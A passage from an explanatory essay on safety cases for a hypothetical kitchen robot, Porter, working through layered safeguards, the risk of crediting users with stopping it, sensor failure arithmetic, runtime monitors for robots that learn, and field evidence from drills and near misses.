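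Counting on the user to press stop becomes dangerous when it leads the maker to leave out a better safeguard. If Porter's maker claims that the user will stop the robot 90% of the time and omits a sensor to save money, people will suffer nine times as many injuries as the safety case predicts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes the criticism that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, and an untested 90% in a neat table is a good example. The maker should therefore provide the button but not rely on it to meet the target.

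### The case rebuilt without relying on the user

The new version keeps the top claim and follows the order in ISO 12100. Suppose that limits on force and speed make 80% of the dangerous movements harmless, and that an automatic stop prevents 90% of the remaining injuries:

| Layer | Injuries left per year | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 200 | Tests and logs of dangerous movements |
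| Force and speed limits | 40 | Impact and squeezing tests with adult and child dummies, including after software faults |
| Automatic stop near people | 4 | Failure rates, and tests with children, dark clothes, blankets and dirty sensors |
| User presses stop | 3.6 | Proof that the button works and people can find it; the case claims no percentage |

The first two layers reduce injuries from 200 to 4, which meets the target of 20 without the user's help. The user prevents about one more injury every two years, which is a margin beyond the target. The user may prevent even fewer, because a movement that gets past both layers is probably also hard for a person to catch.

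The speed limit provides much of the protection. If the arm and its load hit like a 4 kg object, a blow carries 2 joules at 1 m/s and a sixteenth of that at 0.25 m/s. Moving the arm one metre then takes four seconds instead of one, which is a small delay for a robot that clears tables. But a slow arm can still crush a finger against the table, so the force limit has to work as well. Neither limit makes hot soup or a knife safe, so Porter should refuse to carry them.

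Slower movement also makes the automatic stop easier to build. If the sensor and brakes together need half a second, the arm travels 12.5 cm before it stops, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 80 cm. The sensor has to react when the person is at least 93 cm away, so a one-metre zone leaves only 7 cm to spare. Someone who lunges forward could still touch the moving arm, which is another reason to make contact harmless.

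A one-metre zone would make Porter stop constantly in a small kitchen, so its owner might tape over the sensor. ISO 12100 requires designers to consider what might tempt users to defeat a safeguard. The maker could have Porter wait until the kitchen is empty, or test whether an even slower arm could work safely near people.

It might also let the arm move at full speed whenever the sensor sees nobody. Both layers would then depend on the same sensor. If a dirty lens disabled them in 5% of the 200 dangerous movements a year, those ten movements would all cause injuries. The other 190 would cause 3.8 injuries, so the yearly total would rise from 4 to about 14. That would still meet the target, but most of the safety margin would be gone. A fixed speed limit that works without the sensor avoids this problem.

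Porter should also stop its arm by itself if the sensor fails. In the first version of the case, a person might have had to notice that failure.

The safety case is harder to maintain when the robot can learn new skills. Eder and colleagues point out that traditional safety assessment requires a finished robot and a known task, which doesn't fit a robot that people can teach new tasks. They discuss adding a monitor that checks the robot's behaviour against fixed safety rules while the robot runs and blocks anything that would break them. The monitor has to check only what the robot is doing at the time, not everything it might learn. An owner could teach Porter to stack bowls, for example, and the monitor would still block any movement above the speed limit.

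None of this prevents Porter from bringing the wrong drink. The maker can reasonably rely on the user to catch such task failures, but it should make that argument separately.

### What would justify more credit for users

A maker that wants to count on users for more than a margin needs evidence from homes:

- a record of all dangerous movements, including those nobody noticed, so that the successful stops don't stand alone
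- how often someone able to stop the robot was watching when a person was within its reach
- the time from the start of the movement until the robot was safe, measured in surprise drills several months after purchase
- separate results for owners, visitors, older people and anyone else who may be alone with the robot
- every attempt to stop the robot that failed, and the reason
- new results after any update that changes how the robot moves or stops

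In a drill, the arm could make a sudden but harmless movement at a random time while someone is nearby. Participants would have to agree to this beforehand without knowing the day. If nobody is watching, the drill counts as a failure.

To show with 95% confidence that users stop the robot at least 90% of the time, the maker would need 29 drills in different homes with no failures (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). With one failure, it would need 46 drills in total. At the 11% stop rate in the illustration, only about three of the first 29 households would stop the robot, so the maker would quickly see that its claim was wrong.

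Near misses would provide further evidence. Bridges and colleagues estimate that plants should report 20 to 100 near misses for every loss, but report about two. Porter could record them automatically, since few owners will report one to the maker. Under ISO 12100, designers should not treat a lack of accidents as proof of low risk, so a year without injuries would not be enough.
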